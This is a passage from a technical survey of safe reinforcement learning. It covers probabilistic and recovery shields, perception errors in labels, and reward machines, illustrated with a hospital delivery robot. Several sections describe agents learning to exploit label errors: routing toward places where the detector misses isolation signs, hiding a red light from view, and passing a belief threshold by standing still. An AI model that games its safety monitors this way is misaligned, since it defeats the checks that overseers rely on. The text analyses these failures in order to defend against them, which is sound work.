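For the robot with unreliable brakes, the engineer needs probabilities. A probabilistic shield uses a horizon of $h$ steps and a threshold $\varepsilon$. It passes an action if the lowest achievable probability of a violation within $h$ steps after that action is at most $\varepsilon$. The engineer computes these probabilities backwards:

$$r_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, r_{h-1}(s')$$

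with $r$ equal to 1 in every violating state, and $r_0$ equal to 0 in all others. The horizon is there because, over unlimited time, an event with even a tiny chance at each step becomes almost certain.

Suppose braking fails 10% of the time and the risk threshold is 5%. At position 4 and speed 1, holding takes the robot to position 5 at speed 1, where it has to brake immediately and has a 10% chance of failing, so the shield blocks holding. If the robot brakes at position 4 instead, it enters the room only if the brakes fail twice in a row. This is a 1% risk, so the shield allows braking. But if the brakes fail once, the robot is at position 5 with a 10% risk and no action that meets the threshold. The engineer has to define a fallback for these states, such as taking the least risky action available.

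A second drone experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested this kind of shield. The drone had to fly past buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that wind would push it off course. The researchers used a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 3% and 5%. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. The zero-risk shield sent the drone on a long detour around a building, while the other two let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from them than the unshielded drone flew. Agents learned faster and earned more reward with these two shields than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. Researchers set the wind probabilities themselves in a simulation, but a hospital would have to estimate how often its brakes fail.

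This definition bounds the risk of the best continuation but not of the policy in use, because the agent doesn't have to follow that continuation. Suppose a shortcut past the open isolation room carries a 4% risk that the robot slides in, and afterwards the robot could return to base with no further risk. The shield allows the shortcut because 4% is below the 5% limit. When the robot comes to the shortcut again, the shield makes the same calculation and allows it again. After ten shortcuts, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about 34%.

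*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this and explains why its definition allows it. A shield could block a risky action because the agent had taken risks earlier, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. A shield that blocked every action with substantial risk could leave the agent with no permitted actions, even where a safe policy exists.

### Bounding the policy itself

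To keep a policy's overall probability of a violation within a limit $p$, the shield has to track the risk already taken. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) does this by state augmentation, adding to every state a safety level, which is the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from that state. The run starts with a safety level of $p$. With each action, the agent also chooses a safety level for every state that might come next. The average of these levels, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must not exceed the current level, and no state may receive a level below the lowest risk achievable from it.

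These conditions are enough to limit the total risk. The lowest achievable risk in a violating state is 1, so the safety level there must be 1. The average safety level never rises above its starting value $p$, so the agent reaches a violating state with probability at most $p$. This bound holds for the whole run, however long it is, and for every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and safety level.

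With a limit of 5%, the robot may take the 4% shortcut once. If it gets past safely, its new level $q$ must satisfy

$$0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times q \le 0.05$$

so $q$ is at most about 1%. At the next shortcut the robot can't simply go ahead. It may still take the shortcut at random about a quarter of the time, which brings the total risk to exactly 5%.

The guarantee holds only if the model is finite and the engineer knows its safety-relevant probabilities. The engineer also needs an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk in each state. The standard iterative method approaches that risk from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that gives an upper bound. In their simulations, the agent stayed within its limit during and after training, but it learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially where the safe route was much longer than the direct one. The largest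 simulation was a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states.

The extra choices also make the learning problem harder. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this shield with RECREG in four simulated environments with known dynamics. Both met their safety limits, allowing for sampling error, but the safety-level shield earned less reward in all four.

If the engineer has no model, the agent can learn an estimate of the risk. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a shield that gives each state a budget of expected cost instead of a probability. A second network, the backup critic, learns to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action. The agent proposes probabilities for its actions and a budget for each. If the average proposed budget is more than the agent has left, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest.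 For example, ignoring discounting, if the proposal has an expected cost of 0.05, the safest action has an expected cost of 0.01, and the agent has 0.03 left, the shield mixes the two equally.

If the run starts with a budget of $x_0$ that is no lower than the critic's own estimate of what is achievable, the policy's expected cost satisfies

$$C \le x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs and $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. Suppose a violation of the isolation rule costs 1 and $\gamma_c$ is 0.99. An error of only 0.01 then adds 2 to the bound, which makes it useless, since the robot can break the rule only once and the cost can't exceed 1. To keep the added term at 0.01, the critic would have to be accurate to within 0.00005 everywhere, and without a model the hospital can't check that. Discounting weakens the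 bound further, because a violation after 300 steps counts as a cost of only about 0.05.

ProSh did better in practice than this bound suggests. On six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, its average cost stayed under the limit throughout two and after the first few steps of two more. In the other two, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the average stayed below the limit but the spread across seeds crossed it. Because these costs are averages over runs, they suit a limit on wear or minor bumps better than a rule that no single run may break. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shielded policies include a near-optimal one, but only for environments without randomness.

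### Unknown probabilities

The hospital can also estimate the probabilities from tests. If the brakes never fail in ten tests, a 95% confidence interval for their failure rate still reaches up to 31%, but a shield built on the observed rate of zero would treat them as perfect. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the interval reaches only 0.37%.

Robust shields use the whole interval. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) let an adversary choose the worst probability within each interval at every step, and the agent's safety budget must be enough for every choice the adversary could make. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy the shield admits satisfies the LTL safety formula with at least the required probability. If the engineer builds the intervals for an overall confidence of 95%, the guarantee holds with that confidence.

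It also depends on a finite abstraction of everything relevant to safety, and on samples of every action in every abstract state. The hospital would need to collect these samples in a simulator or on a test track, since the shield is meant to prevent some of those actions. Sampling can't show that a transition is impossible, so the engineer has to know which transitions can occur, or assume a minimum probability for any that do.

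Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair in variants of three simulated environments. Shields built on simple estimates often missed the required safety probability when the number of samples was small or moderate. Robust shields met it, though at first they reduced the agent's reward, and in one Pacman variant the intervals from the smallest samples were too wide to build a shield. The measured safety rates are rough because each evaluation used 15 episodes, and a policy that fails in 5% of episodes would complete 15 without a failure almost half the time.

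### Continuous motion and recovery

A real robot moves through continuous space, where an engineer can't list every state. For simple motion a formula can take the place of the list. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start from a train that must stop before a point $e$. At speed $v$ and with braking rate $B$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2B$ to stop. The controller decides at least every $T$ seconds, so the train may accelerate at rate $A$ only if

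$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e$$

This is the continuous version of the corridor table. A hospital robot moving at 1 metre per second, with $B = 1$, $A = 0.5$ and $T = 0.5$, could stop within half a metre but would need 1.34 metres of free floor before it was allowed to accelerate.

An engineer proves such a condition once, with a theorem prover, for all values of the constants. Feng and colleagues extend the method to uncertain braking rates. The shield starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as the vehicle measures its acceleration. The proof requires tighter bounds to permit everything the looser ones did, so new measurements never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on an expert having chosen the right form for the unknown dynamics and the measurement noise.

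When the dynamics are too complicated for a formula, a recovery-based shield relies on a backup controller that can keep the system inside a known safe region. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and the backup controller then took over. The shield allows the action if the system would very probably return to the safe region without violating a safety constraint on the way. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately.

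*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) makes these predictions with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each prediction an error bar. Each step has a small risk allowance, and the allowances add up to a limit for the whole run. For instance, an allowance of 0.01% per step over 1,000 steps limits the total risk to 10%, so the run has at least a 90% probability of staying safe. The proof assumes that the robot starts in the safe region, that the backup controller keeps it there, that the dynamics are smooth, that the error bars are accurate, and that a bell curve describes the predictions well enough.

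Accurate error bars require data, and in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments with this shield, some violations occurred early in training, before the models had enough data. By the end of training, there were no violations in any of the ten environments. In the most complex environment, a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller balanced the robot for the entire episode and the learned policy never acted. The usefulness of such a shield is limited by the region over which somebody has verified the backup controller.

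RECREG applies the same approach to rules with memory, such as the isolation rule, by running the safety automaton alongside the environment. It also trains the backup policy to make violations as unlikely as possible. An action passes if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below the allowance for that step. Since the allowances sum to at most $\varepsilon$, Goodall and Belardinelli can bound the risk of the shielded policy itself, whatever the agent proposes. Their proof assumes that the backup policy is safe enough from the start and that the shield computes the risk correctly.

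How far the second assumption holds depends on what the engineer knows. If the engineer knows the probabilities, the guarantee applies from the first step of training. If the agent has to estimate them, the guarantee applies with high confidence once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. If there is no model, the guarantee applies only after learning has converged. The last two cases also assume that the risk of a dangerous action becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps.

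Equal allowances are simple but strict. With a 5% limit over 1,000 steps, each step gets 0.005%, so the shield would never allow the 4% shortcut that a safety-level shield permits once. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also track a remaining budget and subtract from it only the risk of a violation at the current step.

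## How wrong atomic propositions defeat a correct formula

A shield never observes the isolation room itself or the infection-control team's decision. It receives labels, updates the automaton, and allows or blocks actions accordingly. Let $L(s)$ be the set of atomic propositions that are true in state $s$, and $\hat L(s)$ the set that the labelling function reports. A correctness proof for the shield establishes that

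$$\hat L(s_0),\ \hat L(s_1),\ \hat L(s_2),\ \ldots \;\models\; \neg\,\text{enter} \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{cleared}$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". The hospital needs the same statement about $L$. The proof carries over to real events if $L$ and $\hat L$ agree in every state the robot visits. Where they differ, the robot can break the rule while the shield works exactly as designed and a runtime monitor finds nothing wrong.

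### How labels go wrong

Take the rule for repeated isolation orders. The robot's camera looks for an isolation sign on the door and sets *order* when a new one appears. The ward's computer supplies *cleared*, and the robot's position estimate supplies *enter*. For each proposition, one direction of error is usually much worse than the other:

| Proposition | True but not reported | Reported but false |
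|---|---|---|
| *order* | The robot may enter an isolated room | The robot waits for no reason |
| *cleared* | The robot waits longer than necessary | The robot may enter early |
| *enter* | A violation goes unnoticed | The monitor reports a violation that never happened |

If the camera misses the sign, the automaton stays in *open* and the shield lets the robot in. A monitor fails in the same way when its record of a software agent's tool calls is incomplete. Overall accuracy can hide missed signs, because a detector that never reports a sign is 99% accurate if only one door in a hundred has one.

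A single false report of *cleared* moves the automaton from *isolated* to *open*, where it stays until the next order. This makes false reports more harmful than one would expect from their error rate. Suppose the label is wrong in one step out of 1,000, independently at each step, and the robot waits ten minutes at one step per second. The chance of at least one false clearance during the wait is $1 - 0.999^{600}$, or about 45%.

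Labels can also be correct but late. If the position reading is one step old, the corridor shield treats a robot at position 3 with speed 2 as if it were still at position 1. The shield lets the robot hold its speed, and the robot can then no longer stop in time. An engineer who knows the maximum delay can add it to the environment model, which makes the shield brake earlier. A late order is harder to handle. If the team isolates the room at 10:00 but hangs the sign at 10:05, the trace of a robot that enters at 10:02 shows the entry before the order, so even a later check of the trace would find no violation.

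Some labels measure a proxy. *Cleared* is true when the ward's database lists the room as cleared, but the hospital needs to know whether the room is safe to enter. If cleaners mark a job as complete when they start it, the label is wrong until they finish, and a test that compares the label with the database would find no errors.

Better detectors don't help if the formula lacks a necessary proposition. Suppose the robot waits outside the open door and a nurse in the room puts used equipment on its tray. Every label is correct, and the formula holds because the robot hasn't entered, but the robot carries contamination to the next ward. The hospital needs another proposition, such as "the robot is carrying an item from an isolated room", and a rule that uses it. For some concepts, nobody has a reliable detector.

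Finally, training can change the labelling function. To save computation, an engineer may use one neural network to process camera images for both the policy and the sign detector. Preference training then adjusts the shared layers to raise the reward model's score, which can unintentionally change the detector's output. Test results from before the training may therefore no longer apply to the detector.

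*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) ties labels to the reward even more closely. The method uses only the reward to train both a network that turns observations into symbols and an automaton that reads them. The engineer chooses how many symbols there are but not what they mean. In simulated navigation tasks, agents using this method generally earned more reward than agents with ordinary recurrent networks. The advantage was clearest when the agent had to avoid certain items, which Dewidar and Umili attribute to the immediate penalty for touching one. At the hospital, staff who compare recordings can't see whether a room had clearance, so their comparisons would give such a network little signal for distinguishing cleared rooms from uncleared ones. The isolation rule would also have no symbol to refer to, because nothing fixes which symbol means *cleared*.

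### Why one error rate is not enough

Suppose the detector misses the isolation sign in 2% of frames, and the robot goes in only if the detector misses the sign five times in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability is

$$0.02^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about three in a billion. If they are fully correlated, one miss means five misses, and the probability is 2%. A coat hanging over the sign would have this effect, since it hides the sign in every frame.

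Most real detectors fall between these extremes, but even a small share of correlated errors is enough to make the calculation wrong. Say that a coat covers the sign on 1.5% of visits, and that the detector misses 0.5% of frames at random on all other visits. Its miss rate per frame is still about 2%, but it now misses five frames in a row on 1.5% of visits. The engineer can't see this from accuracy per frame and has to count misses over whole visits.

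The average also depends on where the robot goes. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of signs in corridor A, which is well lit, and 5% in corridor B, which is dark but shorter. The staff's preference for fast deliveries could move most trips from A to B:

| | Trips through A | Trips through B | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59% |
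| After preference training | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.51% |

Out of 1,000 trips past a sign, the robot now misses about 45 instead of six, with the same detector. A hospital that required a miss rate below 1% would have approved the detector before training and should reject it afterwards.

The misses also make corridor B more attractive. If waiting for clearance takes four minutes, each miss saves four minutes, or an average of 12 seconds per trip past a sign in B and a quarter of a second in A. A reward model that favours speed would give the policy a higher score for saving those 12 seconds, so training could steer the robot towards places where the detector fails.

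### Learning with noisy labels

In experiments, agents learn to exploit label errors. Most of this research concerns reward machines, which set rewards from labels. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examines two simple ways to use a labelling function that outputs probabilities. Thresholding treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 50%. Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine and updates it as if each label were independent of the earlier ones.

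In one of their tasks, a simulated car must cross a junction without running a red light, but it can't see the light while reversing. If the light is green more often than red, thresholding treats an unseen light as not red. The agent therefore has an incentive to reverse through the junction without waiting. Agents that used thresholding failed to learn this task. The hospital robot could have the same incentive to approach a door from an angle that hides the sign, because most rooms are not under isolation and an unseen sign would count as "no order".

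Belief updating failed in a different way. In a mining task, the agent had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it was unsure which squares contained gold. It usually learned to dig repeatedly in the same square. Each dig raised the agent's estimate of the chance that it had gold, although a second dig there can't find anything that the first one missed. The agent coped much better with errors when Li and colleagues gave it a correct model of how the digs depend on each other.

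Their own method trains a recurrent network to predict the state of the reward machine from the agent's whole history. On two image-based tasks, it did about as well as an agent that was always given the true state. But the network learns from correct states, so training requires perfect labels. A follow-up, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), again found pitfalls in the naive approaches and showed that agents can use the structure of a task even when its labels are uncertain.

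An agent trained on perfect labels may also encounter label errors once it is deployed. In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained ten agents without noise in each of two grid worlds until every agent always succeeded. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button and then looks for a cookie in two rooms. In SymbolWorld, it reads an instruction at the start and goes to the matching symbol. Nodari and Cerutti then tested each agent on 1,000 episodes with corrupted labels, randomly removing or replacing one observation with a set probability at each step.

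| Labels corrupted | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 98.0% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

Failures in SymbolWorld were rare, and every one came from an agent that went to the wrong symbol. If a labelling error happened just as the agent read its instruction, the reward machine moved to the state for a different task, and correct labels afterwards didn't help. Failures were rare mainly because random errors seldom happened at that moment. At the hospital, a covered sign causes an error exactly when the robot needs the label, so errors there aren't spread evenly over time.

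*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parać, Nodari et al., 2026) presents Prob-IRM, which learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels. For each noisy trace, it draws ten possible versions of what really happened. It then searches for a small reward machine that explains most of these versions, giving more weight to those that come up often. The agent keeps a probability for each state of this machine and learns a policy with PPO. The first version of the method, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari et al., 2024), worked only in environments with discrete states.

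Parac and colleagues tested sensors with confidence levels of 100%, 90% and 80%. Confidence here is the probability that an event has happened when the sensor reports it. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the earliest events in each task were noisy. Prob-IRM solved three office-delivery tasks and three tasks with moving balls at 100% and 90% confidence. At 80%, it did worse on the hardest office task, where the agent had to visit four locations in order. An older method that ignores noise did worse with noisy sensors on the tasks it could solve without noise.

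Performance depended heavily on task length. With all sensors at 80%, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. The chance of an error-free trace falls exponentially with length, and the program needs enough of these traces to find the right machine. Thresholding was brittle here too. With sensors at 80%, a threshold of 70% worked, but one of 90% rejected every detection, so the program could learn nothing.

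Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial sensors with trained classifiers. Average F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.95 for the best sensor to 0.59 for the worst, which detected the decorations that the agent had to avoid. With these classifiers, even agents given a correct, handwritten reward machine learned suboptimal policies.

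Prob-IRM treats repeated readings as independent, which limits what a hospital could take from these results. Parac and colleagues show the effect with a sensor that is right 99% of the time. Only two of the 108 squares in their example have a coffee machine, so there is about one false detection for every two true ones, and a detection means only a 65% chance that a machine is there. If the agent stays on the square and the sensor repeats its reading twice, the method's belief rises to 96%, although the agent has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect in their experiments. But if a shield required 95% belief in *cleared*, a robot could pass that threshold and get through the door just by standing still while its sensor repeated the same reading.

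Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent learns for certain whether each episode ended in success or failure, perhaps because a person checks. Staff who can't see clearance in a recording couldn't confirm the outcome. The experiments measured reward, so they don't establish a limit on how often an agent breaks a rule.

### Acting on a set of possible states

A shield can allow for perception errors by considering every state the robot might be in. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to turn each camera image into a set of states. Sundarsingh and colleagues used the same technique for formulas. For images like those used for calibration, the set contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The shield permits an action only if an ordinary shield would permit it in every state in the set.

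In the corridor example, suppose the robot moves at speed 2 and the image is consistent with positions 2 and 3. The ordinary shield allows either braking or holding at position 2 but only braking at position 3, so the robot must brake. If the image is consistent with positions 4 and 5, no action remains, because nothing the robot does at position 5 and speed 2 can keep it safe. Scarbro and colleagues call this situation "stuck". The same method can handle an uncertain automaton. If both *isolated* and *open* are possible, the robot must act as if the room were isolated.

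The shield was tested on a simulated wheeled robot representing an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's position and heading from images, choosing among 15 states, and missions lasted up to 30 steps. Higher coverage led to fewer failures, but the robot got stuck more often because larger sets of possible states have fewer allowed actions in common. At 95% coverage, the robot completed more missions than with a shield that used a single state estimate. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer missions than with the single-estimate shield.

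Scarbro and colleagues wanted to guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, an action the shield permits is safe enough. They didn't prove this, because their calibration data came from a different distribution than the one the shielded robot produces. They suggest collecting new data with the shielded robot, recalibrating and repeating the process, but leave open whether that would establish the guarantee. For perfect perception, they did prove that the risk over $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$ if each permitted action carries a risk of at most $\lambda$ and the agent never gets stuck. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and 30 steps, this bound is 96%, which is a weak assurance even with perfect labels.

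*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids the dependence on how often the robot visits each state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only observations, not the true state. Scarbro and Mangal use labelled data to estimate how often the perception network produces each output in each true state, and put a confidence interval around each rate. The shield then tracks every belief about the current state that fits the intervals and the history. It permits an action only if the action is safe with probability at least $\beta$ under all of these beliefs.

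They work through an example with two states, which could stand for a cleared and an uncleared room, and an observation that could stand for a green lamp at the door. The shield starts with a belief of 40% to 60% that the room is cleared. The network reports a green lamp 70% to 90% of the time if the room is cleared, and 20% to 40% of the time if it isn't. After a green reading, the lowest belief consistent with these intervals is

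$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

and the highest is about 0.87. A shield with a threshold of 0.6 would keep the robot out. If it used only the middle of each interval, it would calculate a belief of 0.73 and let the robot in.

The guarantee depends on all the intervals containing the true rates, which holds with a chosen confidence over the labelled data. If they do, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\beta$ is the threshold and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability of remaining safe after an action that the ordinary shield permits. Even if $\gamma$ is 1, a threshold of 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. Raising that to 99% would require a threshold of about 0.9995. The proof also requires a finite model with known dynamics.

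Scarbro and Mangal compared shields on four simulated problems, with 200 runs for each setting. The interval shield was practical on two of them, the taxiing task and a grid with obstacles where 50 states produce only three different observations. At the setting with the fewest failures for each shield, the results were:

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck |
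|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief from average error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| A sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| All beliefs that fit the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The interval shield had the fewest failures of the three, but it still failed in a quarter of the taxiing runs and got stuck in most of the obstacle runs. On a pole-balancing task, where observations almost identify the state, all the shields that Scarbro and Mangal could run kept the system safe in 97% to 99% of runs, so the simplest shield would be enough for that task.

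The interval shield was also compared with the conformal shield on a separate set of taxiing data. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5%, and completed the other 2%. The interval shield failed in 32%, got stuck in 46%, and completed 22%.

### When the policy visits other states

Conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the calibration and test examples does not change their joint probability. A change of policy can break this assumption. Suppose the hospital calibrates a set-valued sign detector on the old policy's trips, and its sets omit the true label at the rates in the corridor table. Coverage is 99.4% before preference training, which meets a 99% target, but 95.5% afterwards, although the camera and corridors have not changed.

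The separate rates for corridors A and B stay valid after this change, which is why Scarbro and Mangal estimate errors state by state. But if the old policy rarely used corridor B, the hospital has little data from it, and five misses in 100 signs give a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3% for the miss rate. The state must also include everything that affects the detector. A robot that learns to drive faster takes blurrier pictures, so its miss rate in B may rise to 15%, outside the interval. Scarbro and Mangal call a change in the rates themselves "deployment shift", and their guarantee covers it only while the new rates stay inside the intervals.

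Another remedy is to reweight the calibration data to match the new policy. In the corridor example, each trip through B would count nine times as much and each trip through A one ninth as much, which gives the correct new miss rate of 4.5%. These weights are easy to compute for two corridors with known proportions, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that they are hard to compute in practice, particularly for high-dimensional data such as camera images.

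The hospital could also bound the loss of coverage. *C-GRPO* (2026), a method for training language models, does this with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Coverage can't fall by more than this distance. In the corridor example the distance is 0.8, so the bound guarantees only about 19% coverage when actual coverage is 95.5%. In the *C-GRPO* experiments, actual coverage was also well above the bound, even when the researchers calibrated on school mathematics and tested on difficult science questions.

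If the hospital also retrains the policy every month, each policy depends on earlier data and determines which data come next. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that standard guarantees don't directly apply to data with this dependence, and that weighting individual examples doesn't explicitly account for it.

### Checks on the labels

After each round of preference training, the hospital should audit labels in the states that the new policy visits. A person should compare the robot's labels with the door and the infection-control team's records, because the ward's database could repeat a proxy error. The audit has to start from real signs and clearances, since checking only the detector's reports would never find a miss. It should also compare times to catch late labels, and count whole visits instead of frames.

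The audit has to sample signs from the new routes. Finding no misses among 300 signs in corridor B would put an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate there. But 300 signs from the old policy's trips would include only about 30 from B, and finding no misses among those 30 would still be consistent with a miss rate of nearly 10%. If the detector shares weights with the policy, the engineer should freeze a separate copy of the detector before training or repeat the audit after every update.

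A second detector helps most if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the hospital adds a radio tag to each isolation sign, and the robot's receiver misses 1% of tags while its camera misses 2% of signs. Both miss the same sign in 0.02% of cases if the errors are independent, but in up to 1% if they have a common cause, such as a nurse forgetting to hang the tagged sign. The audit should count joint misses directly. One detection is enough to set *order*, but two sources should agree before *cleared* becomes true. This reduces dangerous errors but makes the robot wait unnecessarily more often.

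When the sources disagree or a reading is missing, the robot should treat the room as isolated, wait outside and call a person. The engineer has to choose the waiting place carefully, because a robot that stops in front of a fire door creates a new hazard. Scarbro and colleagues suggest taking another reading as one response to a stuck state. This helps only if the new reading can differ from the old one, so the robot should move to another viewpoint first.

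These waits slow the robot down, and staff who compare runs will tend to prefer those without them. Training may then favour routes where the detector is confidently wrong over routes where it is uncertain, since only uncertainty makes the robot stop. The hospital should record how often the safe default takes effect. If that number drops after preference training and nobody has improved the detectors, the auditor should check the new routes before the robot uses them unsupervised.

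## Putting the constraint into the reward

A shield usually needs a model of the environment, which the hospital may not have. The engineer can instead turn the specification into a reward and train the agent on it. Nothing then blocks forbidden actions, so the agent avoids them only if it learns during training that avoiding them earns more reward.

### Reward machines

Like the safety automaton, a reward machine is a finite automaton that reads labels, but it also attaches a reward to each move between states. In the definition that Parac and colleagues use, the machine has a finite set of states $U$, and its labels come from a set of atomic propositions $\mathcal{P}$. The function $\delta_u$ gives the next state for each state and label, and $\delta_r$ gives the reward for moving from one state to another. The machine starts in $u_0$. The task is complete when the machine reaches the accepting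 state $u_A$, and has permanently failed when it reaches the rejecting state $u_R$.

The robot's machine has the states *waiting*, *released*, *done* and *violated*. Entry without clearance leads from *waiting* to *violated* and earns −10. A delivery leads from *released* to *done* and earns 1, and every other move earns 0. If the ward's computer sends clearance as a single message, one run might look like this:

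| Step | Labels | Move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | *waiting* → *waiting* | 0 |
| 2 | *cleared* | *waiting* → *released* | 0 |
| 3 | – | *released* → *released* | 0 |
| 4 | *enter* | *released* → *released* | 0 |
| 5 | *enter*, *delivered* | *released* → *done* | 1 |

Without the message in step 2, the same entry in step 4 would have earned −10. The robot's position and load would have been identical, so the reward depends on history, contrary to what ordinary learning algorithms assume. An agent that observed only its position and load would learn a single value for "drive in", somewhere between the values with and without clearance.

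The remedy is to pair each environment state $s$ with the machine's state $u$. When the agent takes action $a$ in the pair $(s,u)$, the next pair and the reward are

$$s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a), \qquad u' = \delta_u(u, L(s')), \qquad r = \delta_r(u,u')$$

All three depend only on the current pair and the action, so the pairs form a Markov decision process, called the product. Q-learning or PPO can then run on it unchanged, and the agent learns separate values for driving in from *waiting* and from *released*. The drawback is a larger state space, with up to 2,000 pairs for 500 environment states and four machine states.

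Even without a learned reward, the policy with the highest return may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard conversion from fragments of LTL, which gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. It assumes that actions have no random effects, so that the two policies coincide. When actions do have random effects, discounting can give a higher return to a faster but less reliable route. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a route that succeeds 95% of the time in 10 steps has an expected return of 0.86, while a route that always succeeds in 40 steps has 0.67.

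### Adding the learned reward

To use the staff's comparisons as well, the engineer can add the reward model's score $\hat r$ at each step:

$$r_t = \delta_r(u_t, u_{t+1}) + \lambda\, \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the preferences count. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a learned human reward with the environment's own reward in this way. The −10 is then only a penalty that enough reward from elsewhere can outweigh.

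The Bradley–Terry formula, which *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) states for fragments of runs, shows how quickly preferences can outweigh it. If 90% of raters prefer fragment $A$ to fragment $B$, the fitted scores differ by

$$\hat r(A) - \hat r(B) = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

Suppose raters prefer a moving robot to one standing at a door in nine out of ten pairs of two-second clips. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, five clips of movement are then worth 11 points, which outweighs the violation penalty of 10. A four-minute wait contains 120 clips, so a robot that enters early and spends the time driving gains about 264 points.

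The expected penalty is even smaller when a violation is possible but not certain. A 20% risk of early entry carries an expected penalty of 2 points, so a single preferred fragment is enough to justify the risk.

### Larger penalties, terminal states and strict priority

The obvious way to deter violations is to increase the penalty. If the learned reward lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ at every step, violating the constraint can raise the learned return from that point onwards by at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. For scores between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100 points, so a penalty above 100 outweighs any gain from an action that is certain to violate the constraint. This bound exists only if the engineer clips the reward model's output.

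Risky actions need a larger penalty, because the agent pays it only some of the time. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, give a sufficient condition. They add a reward for satisfying the formula, with weight $w$, to an ordinary reward. The best policy for the sum also does as well as possible on the formula if

$$w > \frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

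where every policy that falls short of the best formula score does so by more than $\varepsilon$. With the numbers above and a gap of 0.01, the weight has to exceed 10,000. Shah and colleagues note that the gap is often unknown, and they tune the weight by experiment. In one simulation, the agent had to keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region without touching a blue one, while other regions offered small bonuses:

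| Weight on the formula | Average visits to an accepting state | Average ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

Doubling the weight from 100 to 200 had no effect, while a weight of 300 changed the behaviour completely. An engineer who tried only the first two might have concluded that the penalty method doesn't work. A very large weight causes a different problem when some risk is unavoidable. If every trip carries a 0.1% chance that a passing bed pushes the robot into the room, a penalty of 10,000 subtracts an average of 10 points per trip. A delivery earns 1 point, so unless the learned reward makes up the difference, the robot does best by never leaving its base.

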